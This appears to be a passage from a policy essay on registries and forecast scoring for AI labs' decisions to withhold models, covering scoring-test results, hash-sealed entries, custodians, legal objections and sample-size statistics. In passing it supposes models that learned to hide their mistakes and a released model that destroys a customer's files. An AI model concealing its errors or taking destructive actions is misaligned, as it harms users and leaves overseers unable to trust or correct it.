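The test stops working if the lab decides first. Suppose a quarter of the models the lab withholds would have been good. An expert adviser who recognises the good ones will object when the lab withholds them. An adviser who knows nothing can endorse every release and object to a random quarter of the refusals. Nobody sees what the withheld models would have done, so the two advisers end up with the same record. Babichenko proves that no scoring test can identify the better-informed party when the decision-maker goes first. He uses this kind of imitation to show that even more complicated tests can't both identify that party and reward the decision-maker for making the best choices.

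An outside adviser should therefore file a recommendation and forecasts before learning what the lab intends to do. The lab can then read the advice and decide. Advice filed after the adviser learns the lab's intentions may still be useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the adviser knew something.

Filing advice first does not make it safe to rank labs by their scores. In the example, the lab wins by releasing bad models that the adviser had mistakenly recommended and withholding good ones that the adviser had correctly recommended. Half of its releases are bad, so they bring no benefit on average. If it had released all the good models and no bad ones, the average benefit would have been 5 for each model it built.

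Babichenko finds a similar conflict when the lab and adviser choose at the same time. A scoring test can then identify the better-informed party. But with two options, no such test can also guarantee more than half the benefit the decision-maker could have achieved by simply trying to do well. Tossing a coin would secure half, if both options bring at least some benefit.

One of his tests rewards the decision-maker for making the same choice as the adviser and penalises a mismatch, with higher stakes when the chosen option turns out to be more valuable. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other is worth 1. A decision-maker who usually picked the better option would risk losing 9 points whenever the adviser chose differently. The best strategy is to pick the better option only 10% of the time, which brings an average benefit of 1.8 instead of the 9 from always picking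 it.

Real labs care about more than winning such a contest, and Babichenko calls the assumption that only winning matters extreme. One side also rarely knows everything the other knows. A government tester may have secret information about criminals and hostile states, while the lab knows how it trained the model. The results also depend on a very long series of decisions. Still, a regulator that supervised the labs with the best records less closely would create some of the same bad incentives.

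Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. A lab could similarly keep a clean record by withholding every borderline model, and its false alarms would stay hidden. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how a lab reached its decision rather than how things turned out, by asking whether it disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings in writing.

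Babichenko describes two ways to avoid the conflict. In one, the observer tests the decision-maker only on occasional decisions, such as the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th, and rewards good results on the rest. Over an endless series of decisions, the tests become so rare that they have almost no effect on the average result. But a lab with 40 decisions would face six tests, and in any of them it might gain by releasing a model it knew to be bad.

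An AI lab would do better to have both sides forecast the results of whatever it chooses to do, and to score the forecasts instead of the decisions. The score can be the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Suppose a lab believes that a model it is about to release has a 30% chance of causing an incident. Its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.30 if it reports 60% to seem cautious. Honest forecasts give the best expected score, and in the long run the better-informed side wins without having to make strange decisions.

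Labs should file forecasts with the registry for the models they release as well as those they withhold, although a good forecasting record on released models may not carry over fully to withheld ones.

### Who should hold the entries

A lab can keep an entry private and still prove later that it has not rewritten the entry. It puts the file through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing one character of the file would produce a different code. When the lab opens the entry years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

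A matching code does not show that the entry was honest or that the lab filed one for every decision. A lab could seal two entries with opposite forecasts and later open only the one that turned out right. It could also lose an embarrassing file. Numbering the entries consecutively would make missing ones noticeable, and an outside custodian with a full copy could open an entry if the lab would not.

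| Who holds the full entries | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | It can start at once and write frankly | It can lose entries or open only the flattering ones |
| An auditor | It can compare entries with the lab's internal files | It may depend on the lab for its income |
| A government institute | It can compare several labs and notice shared problems | Staff may leak entries, and new political leaders may change the rules |
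| The public | Any researcher can check and use the entries | Labs will leave out anything sensitive, and criminals can read the rest |

The most workable arrangement seems to be for the lab to write each entry and give a full copy to an outside custodian on the same day. The public would immediately see the entry's number, its date and the kind of option the lab declined. After three years, the custodian would publish the rest, unless the lab gave a specific reason to keep part of it secret for longer. The custodian could open the entry early after a serious incident involving a similar model.

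Auditors are the obvious choice to keep the registry at first, since several labs are about to hire them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying outside evaluators from a fund to which all participating labs contribute, so that no lab pays its own evaluator. A government institute would be more useful in the long run. If three labs separately withheld models that had learned to hide their mistakes, an auditor who worked for only one of them would not notice the pattern. California already has a confidential channel for reports on labs' internal use of their models, and the state could extend it to rejected releases.

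The entries should preferably be held by a body that cannot punish the lab for what is in them. This arrangement has helped NASA collect frank reports from pilots. A contract or law should also set the date when the entries will be opened, because officials can easily reverse a voluntary policy, as the FDA has shown by repeatedly pausing publication of its refusal letters.

### Objections and replies

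| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Dangerous details.** An entry could help people build weapons or break into computers. | The lab can record the level of danger without the method, and the custodian can keep the entry sealed. For some research ideas even the subject must stay secret, because a refusal suggests that the idea would work. |
| **Trade secrets.** Rivals could save money by reading about failures. | A delay of several years removes much of the value. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original text for five years. |
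| **Competition law.** Labs that tell one another which products they will withhold may appear to be restricting supply together. | Each lab files separately and sees none of its rivals' current entries. The custodian publishes only old entries or combined figures. Labs would still be wise to ask competition authorities first. |
| **Lawsuits.** Opponents could use a lab's own forecast of harm against it in court. | Lawmakers could give honest entries limited protection, as aviation regulators do for reports of mistakes. An entry can also help a lab show that it took a reasonable decision. |
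| **Self-serving reasons.** A lab may write "safety" when the real reason was cost. | The entry includes costs, performance and test results next to the reasons, and an outsider's advice. A knowingly false statement about catastrophic risk could also break state law. |
| **Decisions off the record.** Managers may decide in conversation and write the entry afterwards. | Computer logs can show when a large run stopped or staff began to use a model. An auditor can check whether an entry exists for each one. |
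| **Cost.** Staff have better things to do. | Thirty entries a year at 15 hours each would take 450 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year. Removing secrets before publication would take more. |

The risk of lawsuits is probably the hardest to deal with. Suppose the lab later releases a successor to Larch 7 that destroys a customer's files. The customer's lawyers would point out that the lab had forecast a 20% chance of serious damage from a similar model. The lab's own lawyers would foresee this and advise staff to write as little as possible. Only lawmakers or courts can limit how people use the entry in a lawsuit. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a lab could then protect itself from blame for a reckless release by writing down its doubts beforehand. A reasonable compromise would stop people from using the mere existence of a forecast as proof of negligence but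 let them use test results and other facts.

Self-serving explanations will be hard to detect even with a good form. Chappidi and Singh mention Alpaca, a Stanford language model that critics had accused of producing misinformation. When Stanford took the model offline, a university spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of running it. Cost and misinformation may both have contributed to the decision, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. A commercial lab may be tempted to do the opposite and cite only safety.

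An auditor can measure how many decisions are missing from a registry. Suppose the auditor picks 20 large training runs at random from the lab's computer logs and checks whether each led to a released model or a registry entry. If all 20 did, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of such runs are missing:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

A registry of rejected research directions will always be less complete than one of training runs and finished models. Runs and models leave traces on the lab's computers, but a research idea that a manager rejects in conversation does not.

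Staff could also write entries after the fact. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template in which researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data. Experiments with AI agents are so easy to rerun that researchers may be tempted to look at the results before registering a prediction. According to the paper, the confirmation can't guarantee honesty but should make cheating more damaging to a researcher's reputation. A lab executive who signed and dated an entry would run a similar risk by falsifying the date, particularly if employees could report false dates.

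### How much a dozen entries could show

Even a complete and honest registry would produce reliable statistics slowly. Suppose five labs each file ten entries a year about withheld models, and a quarter of these eventually get a convincing substitute outcome, for example from a rival's release. A year of filing would then lead to about 12 resolved entries. If 3 of the 12 models prove to have been dangerous, the best estimate is that 25% of the labs' refusals prevented serious harm, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. The data would therefore be consistent with nearly all the refusals being false alarms or with more than half of them preventing serious harm.

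Ten times as many entries with the same proportion of dangerous models would narrow the interval to between about 18% and 34%. But filing that many at the same rate would take ten years, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

Twelve entries can still be enough to identify a very bad forecaster. If the labs had put the risk at 60% for each of the 12 models, they should have expected about seven to be dangerous. If those forecasts were right and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer dangerous models would be only 1.5%. But if the labs had put the risk at 40%, the chance would be 23%, so three dangerous models would not be good evidence that they had exaggerated the risk.

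The interval of 5% to 57% is also valid only if the resolved entries are a random sample of all the withheld models, which they would not be. Entries are resolved mainly when another developer builds and releases a similar model. Models that only one lab knows how to build, or that every lab refuses to release, would stay unresolved longest, and they may well be the most dangerous.
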